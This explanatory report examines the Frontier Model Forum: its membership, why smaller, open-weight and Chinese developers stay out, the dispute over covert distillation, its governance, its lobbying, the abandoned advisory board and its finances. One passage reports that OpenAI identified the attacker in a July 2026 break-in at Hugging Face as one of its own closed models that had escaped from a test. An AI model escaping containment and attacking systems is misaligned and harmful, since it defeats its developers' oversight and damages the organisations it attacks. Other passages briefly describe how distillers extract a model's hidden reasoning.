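Meta was still competing to build frontier models. Giving that up would have been one reason to leave the Forum. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported on 12 October that the company had launched a new family of models that it said could compete at the frontier. Meta may also have had a financial commitment to the Forum. If the three-year minimum already applied when Meta joined, and ran from that date, its commitment lasts until at least May 2027.

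## Why are smaller, open-source and Chinese developers not members?

No public document explains why any particular company is outside the Forum. A company might not meet the criteria, might be unable or unwilling to pay, might never have applied, or might be unacceptable to the existing members for political or security reasons. Most Western non-members have probably never applied. The members would probably turn down a Chinese developer, however good its models were.

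There is no public list of applicants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Frontier Model Forum refused a company or the company never applied. The Forum's announcements include the admission of Amazon and Meta but no refusals, though trade bodies rarely announce them. Companies that want to join write to an email address on the membership page, which leaves no public record.

### Smaller developers

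Inflection's absence is the easiest to explain. In July 2023 this American start-up signed the White House commitments, which included a promise to establish or join a body like the Forum. It had raised $1.3 billion the month before and could certainly have paid. But in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and two of its founders, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. By the time Amazon and Meta, the other two signatories outside the Forum, joined in May 2024, Inflection had lost most of the people who could have built a frontier model.

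Mistral, a French developer, was three months old when the Forum launched and had not released anything. It has since become one of Europe's leading AI companies, and investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025, so it could presumably afford the Forum's fee. It is harder to judge whether Mistral meets the 12-month test, because a developer whose best models trail the leaders by about a year might pass with one release and fail before the next.

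Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses and governments, has long regarded itself as qualified for membership. Its written submission to the US Senate, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), described the company as "a frontier foundational model developer" and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as competitors. Companies often overstate their abilities in such documents, so this is weak evidence of its models' capabilities. Cohere also has policies it could show an assessor. Its *Building trust in AI* (2025) presents the governance frameworks that direct how it develops and uses its models.

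Cohere probably isn't short of money either. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, valued Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha together at about $20 billion. The warning in the title came from Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, and it suggests a commercial reason for staying out of the Forum. Cohere offers customers a way to avoid depending on the big American companies, and it would gain little from paying dues to a body those companies run.

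Cost could still deter a much smaller developer. Membership also takes staff time, and a start-up with 30 researchers could spare one much less easily than Google could.

### xAI and Nvidia

Some of the companies outside the Forum are very large. The six members that Meserole listed for the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2026 did not include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or the chipmaker Nvidia.

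Musk announced xAI two weeks before the Forum's launch. The company had no model yet and could hardly have qualified for membership, though Futurism remarked at the time that Musk and xAI had been "left on the sidelines". xAI is now part of SpaceX, and its Grok models compete with those of the Forum's members. It has also published a policy on severe risks, as the Forum requires of its members. xAI (2026), the version that took effect in June 2026, describes how the company plans to reduce significant risks from developing, deploying and releasing its models.

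In an earlier version, xAI (2025) said it tests how easily people can abuse a model, whether the model tends to do things like deceive its users, and whether it has skills, such as hacking, that can do harm as well as good. It also listed "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum" among the standards it refers to. xAI evidently finds the Forum's publications useful and can read them without paying. Joining would mainly give it a seat on the board and access to confidential information about threats. Musk co-founded OpenAI and sued it in 2024, so he may not have wanted to share a confidential channel with it. This doesn't prove that xAI would pass the safety criteria, since a written policy doesn't show whether a company has ever delayed a release.

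Nvidia is best known for its chips, but it also trains models and publishes their weights. Its models may or may not pass the 12-month test. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models available to the public, so Nvidia's open-weight models must have been at least that far behind. Still, the criterion requires "expertise and resources", and Nvidia seems to have both.

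The likelier explanation is that Nvidia has different interests. It sells chips to nearly everyone who trains models, so it benefits when there are many developers. In July 2026 it launched its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to give cybersecurity defenders open AI tools they can trust and control. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Adobe, Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face and IBM among the founding partners.

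### Does the Forum keep out open-weight developers?

Publishing model weights does not by itself disqualify a company from membership. Meta was the leading developer of open-weight models when it joined in May 2024, a month after releasing Llama 3. Among other members, Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Amazon has Ergo.

In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI development, and five months later Meta also joined the Forum. The Alliance began with more than 50 companies, universities and research organisations, including AMD, Intel and Hugging Face. Because none of the Forum's four founders took part and Meta was not yet in the Forum, the Alliance at first looked like a rival, which strengthened the idea that the industry had split into two camps. The two groups were compatible because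 they had different purposes. The Alliance brought together supporters of open development, many of whom had never trained a large model, while the Forum was for developers at the frontier.

A similar division appeared for three days in July 2026, when Washington was considering a ban on Chinese AI models and Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) noted on 24 July that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. By 27 July, BetaKit reported, the biggest AI companies except Anthropic had signed too. The Forum's members evidently have no common position on open weights.

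A stronger complaint is that the Forum's work is more useful to developers of closed models. Many of the safeguards it deals with, such as filtering outputs and monitoring for misuse, work only while the developer controls the model. The same applies to much of the information members share, such as warnings about new jailbreaks. The Forum also requires applicants to assess their models' safety throughout the lifecycle, which is harder once other people can modify the models.

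Other parts of the Forum's work matter at least as much for open weights. A developer of open weights cannot undo a release, so it has a particularly strong reason to find out beforehand whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that publishes all its models would still get something for its dues, though probably less than Anthropic does.

Closed models can also fail people who need them for defence. SiliconANGLE reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tried to use closed frontier models to analyse a break-in in July 2026. The models' safeguards blocked the work, because questions about an attack look much the same whether they come from the victim or the attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), a Chinese developer that is not a Forum member, and the model helped it repel the attack. OpenAI,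 which is a member, then revealed that the attacker was one of its own closed models, which had escaped from a test. One incident can't show which kind of model is safer overall, but this one is a good reason to involve open-weight developers when companies draw up security practices.

### Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers are not absent because their models are too weak. Moonshot, a Beijing company, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026. By Raschka's calculation, which uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December it therefore performed roughly as well as the best closed models of early September. But the Forum would compare it only with models that had been in wide use since 3 December 2025 or earlier, so it had about nine months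 to spare:

| Model | Behind the best closed models | Margin on the 12-month test | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | About 9 months | Yes |
| Amazon's Ergo | About 6 months | About 6 months | Yes |
| An imaginary model | 13 months | 1 month short | No |

The Forum might choose other benchmarks, and Kimi might do worse on them. But Kimi would probably still pass, because its lag would have to be about four times as long for it to fail.

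The safety criteria could be more of an obstacle. If Moonshot lacked the necessary guidelines, review process or outside evaluations, it could probably fix that faster than it could train a new model. Such gaps might explain why one company joined late, but they are a poor explanation for why no Chinese developer has been a member in more than three years.

Some developers outside the Forum have accepted similar obligations elsewhere. On 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. All six Forum members signed, as did Mistral, Cohere, Inflection, xAI and Zhipu AI. The companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep those risks below thresholds set in advance. On paper this is stricter than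 the Forum's condition, which requires only a process that "may" delay or suspend deployment. Signing was easy and a company can break such a promise, but this applies equally to the six members. Zhipu's signature shows that a Chinese developer could make the same public commitments as they did.

Forum members have to trust one another with secrets under their information-sharing agreement, which the Seoul signatories did not have to do. A Chinese company that joined the agreement could learn of weaknesses in American models before anyone had fixed them. Meserole told the House committee that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced AI agents in their operations. Given that concern, the directors seem very unlikely to vote to admit Moonshot.

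American law would also make it harder to admit a Chinese member. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. If six American companies need that guidance to share information among themselves, they would need it far more with a Chinese member. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, so American companies generally need a licence to send it controlled technology. Some of what members tell one another might count as controlled technology, although material they publish openly generally does not.

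### The dispute over distillation

Relations got worse in 2026 because of distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to imitate the answers. The answers are especially valuable if they include the teacher's reasoning, so some developers try to extract reasoning that the teacher's owner normally hides. For example, they ask the teacher to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade.

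Companies often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation*, a Frontier Model Forum brief from 23 February 2026, accepts this practice, as well as distillation from an open-source model whose licence permits it. It objects to covert copying, which often breaks the terms of use. The safety concern is that the copy can acquire the original model's skill at programming or biology without its safeguards. The brief does not name any country or company as a culprit, and it warns that each method used for covert copying also has innocent uses, which makes abuse hard to detect.

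Others have accused specific developers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argues that there is clear evidence of Chinese companies trying to copy leading models in this way. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Anthropic made the same accusation against Moonshot in February 2026. The accusers are competitors with a commercial interest in stopping cheap imitations, but they also have the account records that would reveal such copying.

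On 6 April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, welcomed this as a strong first step. In June Meserole told Congress that "foreign rivals" could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that hackers linked to foreign states could then use the results against the United States. If Moonshot applied now, it would be applying to a group whose members share information about companies like it.

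At least one other AI industry group admits Chinese companies. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which Anthropic and OpenAI helped to start in December 2025, had 305 members by October 2026, including Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It develops open standards that let AI agents work with other software and with one another. Its members can work with Ant because the standards are meant for everyone and developing them doesn't require members to reveal how to break into their models.

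### Is a small membership better?

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a Cohere essay of 13 September 2026 subtitled "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel", Gomez argued against leaving the rules to a few companies. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was about who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. He was attacking the largest developers' request for looser competition rules, but his argument also applies to the Forum, in which six companies write down good practice for the whole industry.

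Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit rating firms a special status in its rules and never published criteria for how others could earn it. Only three firms held that status 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who could sell and service them.

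The comparison with the rating firms only partly fits. The Forum has published its criteria, though they are vague, and developers don't need to be members to sell a model. But its membership hasn't changed since May 2024, and if legislators turn its recommendations into law, Cohere will have to follow rules that its competitors drafted.

The members also disagree about regulation, which makes "cartel" a strong word for them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy positions of the five Forum members other than Amazon. Anthropic wants a government agency that can block a dangerous model, while Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects any review before release. These companies would find it hard to agree on a complete set of rules, but they could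 still agree on a particular rule that happened to burden smaller competitors.

On 15 September, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported Gomez's objection to leaving AI safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley". OpenAI confirmed the same day that it was working with two rivals on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. That group would be even smaller at the start than the Forum. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Stan lists Nick Clegg among the recent critics of industry self-policing. Clegg had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum in 2024, but had since left the company.

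The best reply to Gomez is that a body concerned with frontier risks needs companies with experience of them. The Frontier Model Forum says that it draws on its members' "technical and operational expertise". A company whose model has come close to giving useful help with a dangerous virus knows which tests revealed the problem and which safeguards failed, so it can contribute much more than a company whose models have never come close. This is a good argument for having such companies describe the dangers, but a less convincing one for letting them decide how much everyone must spend on preventing them. Cohere also has relevant experience, since banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries run its systems.

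A small group can also keep secrets and act quickly more easily. Each additional member could leak an unfixed jailbreak, and adds a legal department that must approve agreements. Even the plan to share information about Chinese copying began with only three of the six companies.

The main drawback of the limited membership is that an attacker blocked by the six member companies can try another developer's model. The members' precautions cannot contain a capability for long if other developers can reproduce it and take no precautions of their own. Suppose the members discover in September that their newest models can help an amateur hacker break into a hospital's computers, and they add safeguards. If open-weight models are three months behind, by December the amateur may be able to download one with similar abilities and strip out whatever protection it has. Three months is only a rough guide,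 because hacking skill may not spread at the same pace as benchmark scores.

A small membership is therefore easier to defend for sharing secrets than for setting standards. The Forum uses the same six companies for both, but it does not have to. Meserole described the information-sharing agreement as a "side agreement", so the Forum could presumably admit a company without including it in that agreement. The Agentic AI Foundation has gold, silver and associate members, and the Forum has invited outside experts to its biosafety meetings. The Forum could let Mistral and Cohere help write its recommendations, and ask Chinese developers to comment on drafts, without telling any of them about unfixed weaknesses.

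## Who controls the Forum, and what became of its advisory board?

The member companies control the Forum. Each appoints one director, and the directors oversee Chris Meserole, who runs it day to day. The founders promised an advisory board that would have given outsiders a regular say. The Forum repeated that promise for more than a year, then dropped it from its website, and probably nobody ever served on the board.

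### How companies control a corporation without shareholders

The founders set up the Forum in 2023 as a Delaware corporation, Frontier Model Forum Inc, which gives an address in Palo Alto, California. An ordinary corporation has shareholders, who elect its directors, but the Forum has member companies instead. It told the tax authorities this in its first Form 990, which Siviq reproduces under the Forum's employer number, 93-3755892. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024, and Meserole signed it in February 2025.

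The Forum has one class of voting members, and each member may appoint one director, so Anthropic had as many seats as Google, a far larger company. Nobody outside the membership could appoint a director. Other trade associations sometimes give extra votes to the companies that pay most, or sell a cheaper membership without a vote.

The Forum also reported that the board's decisions do not need approval from the members or anyone else. A company that dislikes a decision therefore has to object through its director. The bylaws would show, for instance, whether a simple majority is enough to pass a proposal or one company can block it, but the Forum does not publish them.

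None of the six companies can outvote the others on its own, but some have financial ties. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether these ties make some directors more likely to vote together. The ties could matter very little, because the investors compete with the companies they have invested in.

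In June 2026, Siviq still had only this return, although the next one, for the year ending June 2025, was due by May 2026 even with the longest extension. Some answers in the first return may therefore be out of date, especially those about internal policies.

### Who are the directors?

The return names five company directors for the first year but not their employers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, served until October 2023. Michael Sellitto, also of Anthropic, presumably took over the seat. Anna Makanju worked for OpenAI and Natasha Crampton for Microsoft, which leaves Nicklas Lundblad as Google's director. The Frontier Model Forum gave the directors' job titles in its December 2025 annual report, by which time two of the four founders had changed their representative:

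| Company | July 2023 to June 2024 | December 2025 | Job title in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jack Clark, then Michael Sellitto | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Nicklas Lundblad | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
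| OpenAI | Anna Makanju | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |
| Amazon | None listed | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Meta | None listed | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |

Amazon and Meta joined only six weeks before the end of the first year, so they may not have appointed anyone by then.

At least four of the six directors in the later list worked in policy or public affairs. Crampton was responsible for Microsoft's internal rules on AI, and Foster's title does not show whether the job involved policy. Nobody on the list had a research scientist's or security engineer's title.

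A board of policy specialists is slightly surprising for an organisation that writes about virology tests and cyberattacks, though there are sensible reasons for it. Directors have to get their companies to agree to things, which is a normal part of policy work. Policy staff also know what regulators are asking for, and the companies can send their scientists to the working groups. But policy specialists are not well placed to notice that a proposed safety test is poor. They also have some reason to favour publications that help them persuade governments, since that is part of their ordinary jobs.

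The directors probably leave a good deal to Meserole. In its return, the Forum reported an average of one hour's work a week for each company director and 40 for him. Many non-profits enter one hour by convention for unpaid directors, so the figure is not a reliable measure of their work. The Forum also mentioned a "bimonthly update" to the board, which could mean every two months or twice a month.

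### Why does the tax return call four directors independent?

The Forum told the tax authorities that it had five voting directors, four of them independent. Calling four of them independent looks odd, because every company director's employer had an interest in what the Forum did.

The tax test for a director's independence concerns financial ties to the organisation filing the return. A director fails if they draw a salary from it, earn more than $10,000 from it as a contractor, or have certain business dealings with it. Pay from a related organisation can also count, but a member firm would be related to the Forum only if it controlled the Forum, for example by appointing most of the directors, and none of the founders could do that. Crampton's salary came from Microsoft, not the Forum, so Crampton was independent for tax purposes.

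The test helps identify people who might enrich themselves at a non-profit's expense, such as a director who votes for his own consulting contract. It doesn't measure whether a director could support a safety recommendation that would cost his employer money, and none of the four was independent in that sense.

The fifth voting director was probably Meserole. The Forum listed him as both an officer and a director, and as a paid employee he would fail the test, which would explain the count of four out of five. But four members with one appointment each can fill only four seats, so either the bylaws gave the executive director a seat or the Forum made a mistake on the form. If Meserole had a vote, he could have broken a tie between the four companies. The later list of directors does not include him, and six companies can tie three to three.

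### Chris Meserole and the staff

The four founders named Chris Meserole as the first executive director in October 2023. He had directed work on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. His background is in computational social science and interpretable machine learning, which tries to make a model's decisions understandable to people.

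Before joining the Forum, Meserole worked on how extremists and governments abuse technology. According to his official Forum biography, he testified about surveillance with AI and organised an unofficial dialogue between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security. He also helped lead a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. That work gave him experience of how competing technology companies work together on a security problem.

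It probably helps that he did not come from one of the founding companies, because rivals might have worried that a former Google or OpenAI manager would favour his old employer. But the founders chose him and the board can presumably dismiss him, so he can mediate between the companies more easily than he can oppose them all.

The return contains two figures for his pay, because the form reports individuals' pay by calendar year and expenses by financial year. He earned $88,172 in the last months of 2023. For the whole financial year, the Forum recorded $288,172 in pay for officers and directors, and he was the only one it paid. The difference of exactly $200,000 covers the first half of 2024, which suggests a salary of about $400,000 a year. The Forum reported that independent people had set the salary using data on comparable jobs, and that the board had documented the process.

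The Forum hired its first employee besides Meserole in March 2024. Its current size is unclear, since Meserole is the only staff member named in the annual report and the Forum's website menu listed no staff page in April 2026. Specialists from the member firms also take part in the working groups, so a count of employees would understate how many people are involved.

### Which internal policies did it have?

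In its first tax return, the Forum reported a conflict-of-interest policy but no written policy on whistleblowers or on keeping and destroying documents. Tax law requires none of these. The form covers them because they are common signs of a well-run organisation.

Each director signs a statement every year confirming that they have read the conflict-of-interest policy and agree to follow it. Some people must also disclose financial interests and family ties that could cause a conflict. Disclosure would help if a director's brother owned a company bidding for a Forum contract. It does much less about the most obvious conflict, that directors work for the companies whose conduct the Forum writes about, because everyone on the board already knows this.

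The lack of a whistleblower policy was less serious than it sounds. The Forum had only two known employees by the end of the year, and federal law protects some whistleblowers whether or not their employer has a policy. Such a policy would also normally cover people who report wrongdoing at the Forum itself, so an engineer at Meta or OpenAI who wanted to report a dangerous model would need protection from their own employer.

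No outside accountant audited or reviewed the Forum's accounts for that year. Wegner CPAs, an accounting firm, prepared the tax return, but that does not involve checking the books as an auditor would. A new organisation with $2 million in income can reasonably decide that an audit is not worth the cost. The Forum was still writing its policies that year, so it may have filled these gaps since.

### Does the Forum lobby?

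The Frontier Model Forum says on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". Whether this is true depends on what counts as lobbying.

In everyday speech, a lobbyist is anyone who tries to influence what legislators or officials decide. American tax law defines lobbying more narrowly. For a trade association, it includes communicating with legislators or their staff to support or oppose a specific bill or legislative proposal, and approaching the most senior executive branch officials about their official actions. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires many professional lobbyists to register, exempts public testimony to a congressional committee and replies to an agency's published request for comments.

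Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum has "a policy against lobbying", although the law allows a 501(c)(6) organisation to lobby without limit for its members' common interests. For details he referred to the governance section of the Forum's website, which does not define "lobbying".

The Forum's first tax return supports the statement. Its list of expenses has no entry for lobbying fees. The Forum answered yes when asked whether it had made "only in-house lobbying expenditures of $2,000 or less", but an organisation that spent nothing would give the same answer, so this doesn't show that the Forum lobbied. The answer does rule out hired lobbyists and any substantial lobbying by staff, since even the full $2,000 would have paid for only about ten hours of Meserole's time.

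That return ended almost two years before Meserole appeared before Congress, so his testimony needs a separate look. He said that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then recommended several things to policymakers:

- They should strengthen existing channels for sharing information and not create entirely new ones.
- They should give companies clear guidance on what security information antitrust and export control law allows them to share.
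- They should explain when the public might gain access to sensitive information that companies give the government voluntarily.

The first of these would benefit the Forum directly, since it runs one of the existing channels. Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch". He may well be right, but as the director of an existing institution he has an obvious interest in this advice.

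He went further when answering questions. According to the transcript in Hendrix, he said that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Its members had not discussed countering it at all. He thought there was "some low-hanging fruit" for dealing with it. Most listeners would have understood this as a request to relax or at least clarify the antitrust rules.

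However, Meserole endorsed no particular bill at the hearing, while another witness, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, urged the committee to pass the Securing Open Source Software Act. When a congressman asked which agency should vet new models, Meserole praised the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body for AI, but did not say it should vet them. He declined to comment on whether America needed a strategy for open-weight models, because the Forum dealt mainly with safety and security.

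The Forum has also used written comments to ask for a policy. On 14 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) answered a White House request for ideas about a national plan for AI. Meserole later told Congress that the Forum had encouraged the government to develop serious expertise in testing models, and had been pleased when CAISI received the power to do much of this work. Although the Forum was asking for a policy, this was not lobbying under the disclosure law, because the government had requested comments.

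The Forum also reaches officials through technical cooperation. In *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, it announced that it would join a group of companies, civil society organisations and experts convened by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. People who help an agency work out how to test models may influence later rules more than people who lobby senators.

The Frontier Model Forum may also be active in Brussels. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its facts, cites the EU Transparency Register as a source for the Forum's web address. The register lists organisations that try to influence EU policy and law. If the Forum has an entry, that would not prove it had lobbied anyone. The register's guidelines require organisations to register before speaking at a public hearing of a European Parliament committee, and the EU encourages those answering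 the European Commission's public consultations to register as well. The EU also defines the activities the register covers more broadly than American tax law defines lobbying, so the Forum could be listed and still be right that it does not lobby in the American sense.

On the available evidence, the Forum's statement is accurate in the legal sense but somewhat misleading in the everyday sense. The Forum does not appear to campaign for or against bills, but it does tell governments what it wants them to do.

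Meserole justifies this restraint by saying that the public and policymakers need a credible source of information about advanced models. The restraint is also practical, because the members disagree about regulation and would struggle to agree on what to lobby for. Each member can still lobby for itself and cite the Forum's publications when it does. At the June hearing, Google's witness told the committee that AI was too important not to regulate well.

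### What became of the advisory board?

Of the two boards the founders promised in July 2023, the executive board exists, under the name "operating board". The advisory board appears only in the Forum's announcements, and eventually not even there:

| Date | Published wording |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Forum will establish an advisory board "over the coming months" to "help guide its strategy and priorities" |
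| October 2023 | The same promise, again for "the coming months" |
| September 2024 | A "global advisory board" will inform the Forum's work |
| December 2025 | The annual report names the directors and does not mention an advisory board |
| September 2026 | The website no longer mentions one |

The Frontier Model Forum's description of its advisory board's role became weaker over time. According to the launch text, which also appears in the Forum's *Our purpose*, the board would help guide the organisation. In 2024 the Forum wrote only that its work "will also be informed by" the board, though it was more specific about who would sit on it, mentioning leaders from academia and civil society.

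Someone removed the sentence about the advisory board at some point in the next two years. The sentence before it, about Meserole and the operating board, remained word for word, so this looks more like a deliberate cut than an accident in a general rewrite.

The Forum almost certainly never appointed the board. None of these documents names a member. The achievements listed in the Forum's first tax return include new membership criteria, an application process and the hiring of staff, but no advisory board. In the annual report, which covers the two years to June 2025, Meserole thanked experts from academia and civil society for their time but did not mention an advisory board. The Forum could have appointed a board and quietly dissolved it, but that would be strange, because the main public benefit of having respected outsiders on a board comes from announcing their names.

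The October 2023 announcement also described an advisory committee for the AI Safety Fund, the separate grant fund. The committee is easy to confuse with the missing board, but its job was to support the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that first ran the fund, and it had no role in guiding the Forum. It was to consist of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

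Neither the Forum nor its members have explained what happened to the advisory board. The simplest explanation is that the board was never urgent. The Forum began with one employee and had to build everything else first, and by the time it had more staff, nobody was pressing for the board. The companies may also have become reluctant to invite critics to comment on their strategy.

Choosing the advisory board's members could also have been awkward, because six companies would have had to agree on every name. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then abolished it little more than a week later after employees objected to one of the appointees.

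Confidentiality is a less convincing explanation. Members exchange information about unfixed weaknesses, but advisers on strategy would not need to see it. GIFCT, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also deals with sensitive material, and it has both an operating board of companies and an independent advisory committee with members from governments and civil society. Meserole had served on the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, which gives civil society a voice in an agreement between governments and technology companies on extremist content online. The people in charge of the Forum had therefore seen advisory bodies like these work elsewhere.

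### What outside advice does the Forum get instead?

The most substantial outside advice comes from expert working groups. The biosafety group has discussed how someone might misuse a model, how to test for this, and which safeguards would help. Before the Forum publishes anything, a virologist in such a group can point out an unrealistic test question. This may improve a brief more than advice from a distinguished board that meets twice a year.

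But the members still have much influence over the result. One brief that grew out of the biosafety meetings covered which test results developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The Forum described it as reflecting preliminary thinking "across FMF member firms". It presented another brief, on when a model's biological skills call for extra safeguards, as an "emerging industry consensus". The outside experts helped inform these documents, but readers can't tell whether the experts agreed with them.

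The Forum also organises public events. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it held a ten-person panel discussion on frontier AI frameworks. People can raise objections at such events, but nobody has to act on them.

Public comment is open to far more people. When the Frontier Model Forum released its scheme for rating jailbreaks, it invited outside experts and organisations to email their views. It promised to review them "in consultation with our members" and to use "relevant input" in the next version. The members will therefore have a say in judging criticism of a scheme their own staff helped write. Three of the directors listed in 2025, Larter, Crampton and Baker, had already praised the scheme in the announcement. The Forum did not promise to publish the comments or explain why it rejected any. A US government agency that proposes a regulation normally has to respond to important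 objections, and a court can overturn the rule if it does not.

All these arrangements let outsiders comment on subjects the Forum has already chosen. A biologist in the working group who thinks the Forum has set its threshold for dangerous capabilities too high can argue for a lower one, and the staff may change the draft. But the working group has no authority over which dangers the Forum works on or which companies it admits. The founders had promised an advisory board that would help with "strategy and priorities", which would have covered at least the choice of dangers.

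An advisory board could not have forced the directors to do anything, and the companies would probably have chosen its members. But the public would have known who the members were. Journalists and legislators could have asked them whether the Forum listened to them, and a resignation in protest would have been hard to hide. In its annual report, the Forum does not name the outside experts in its biosafety group, so the public would be unlikely to hear if one of them stopped attending because the companies ignored her advice.

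## Who pays for it, and how much?

The member companies pay for the Forum, apparently in equal shares of about $500,000 a year. These fees brought in $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, a tiny sum for companies of this size. Outside donors have given money to the AI Safety Fund, a separate grant fund, but there is no record of non-members paying the Forum's running costs.

### The accounts for the first two years

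Between July 2023 and June 2024 the Forum took in $2,001,096, according to the tax return on Siviq. Of this, $2,000,000 was membership dues, $1,094 was miscellaneous income and $2 came from investments.

The Forum spent $1,026,420, about half of its income:

| Expense, FY2024 | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $401,888 | 39% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 20% |
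| Advertising | $165,105 | 16% |
| Other outside services | $77,864 | 8% |
| Travel | $73,882 | 7% |
| Everything else | $105,403 | 10% |

The Forum did not explain the legal fees, but a new corporation needs bylaws and contracts, and rivals need advice on antitrust law before they exchange information. The advertising is more surprising because it cost twice as much as the wages of all staff except Meserole ($80,833), in a year when the Forum had published only a few briefs. This line of the form also covers promotion, so the money may have gone on publicity for the launch. Conferences and meetings cost only $3,953, although the Forum listed working groups among its main activities. The members probably hosted these meetings or held them online.

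Meserole's pay was the largest single expense. He earned $288,172 for about nine months' work in the financial year, or 14% of revenue. Siviq gets only 4.4% because Siviq divides the $88,172 he earned in the last months of 2023 by the whole financial year's revenue. That lower figure puts the Forum's top salary above those of only 32% of similar non-profits.

The Forum ended the year with a surplus of $974,676. It could spend less than half of this immediately, because it had $403,356 in cash and savings and was still waiting for $500,000 in payments.

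There is much less information about the second year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* gives operating revenue of $3,000,000 for FY2025 and divides the spending into three categories, but doesn't give the total:

| | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenue | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Total spending | $1.03 million (from the tax return) | Not published |
| Programmes | 55%, or about $565,000 | 61% |
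| Administration | 42%, or about $431,000 | 35% |
| Development | 3%, or about $31,000 | 4% |

The years in this table follow the order of the figures in the annual report. That order is plausible because each set of figures adds up to 100% and a new organisation has to spend a lot on setting itself up. It can't be checked against the tax return, because the Forum did not divide its expenses by purpose there, which trade associations are not required to do.

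The return helps explain the categories. Programmes are the briefs, best practices and working groups, and administration includes hiring. "Development" seems to mean recruiting and looking after members rather than fundraising, its usual meaning, because the Forum described its membership fees, new admission criteria and application process under that heading.

No later accounts appear to be public. The Frontier Model Forum's publications page includes testimony from June 2026, but its latest financial report is from December 2025. If the Forum takes the longest extension, its return for the year to June 2026 is not due until May 2027. If it had the same six members and charged the same fees, its income that year would again have been about $3 million.

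### Does each member pay $500,000?

The Forum does not publish its fee, but the totals suggest that each member pays $500,000 a year. The four founders paid $2.0 million in the first year, an average of $500,000. Six members presumably paid the $3.0 million in the second, again $500,000 each. The $500,000 that the Forum was owed in June 2024 would be one company's unpaid fee. If this is right, the three-year commitment costs a new member $1.5 million.

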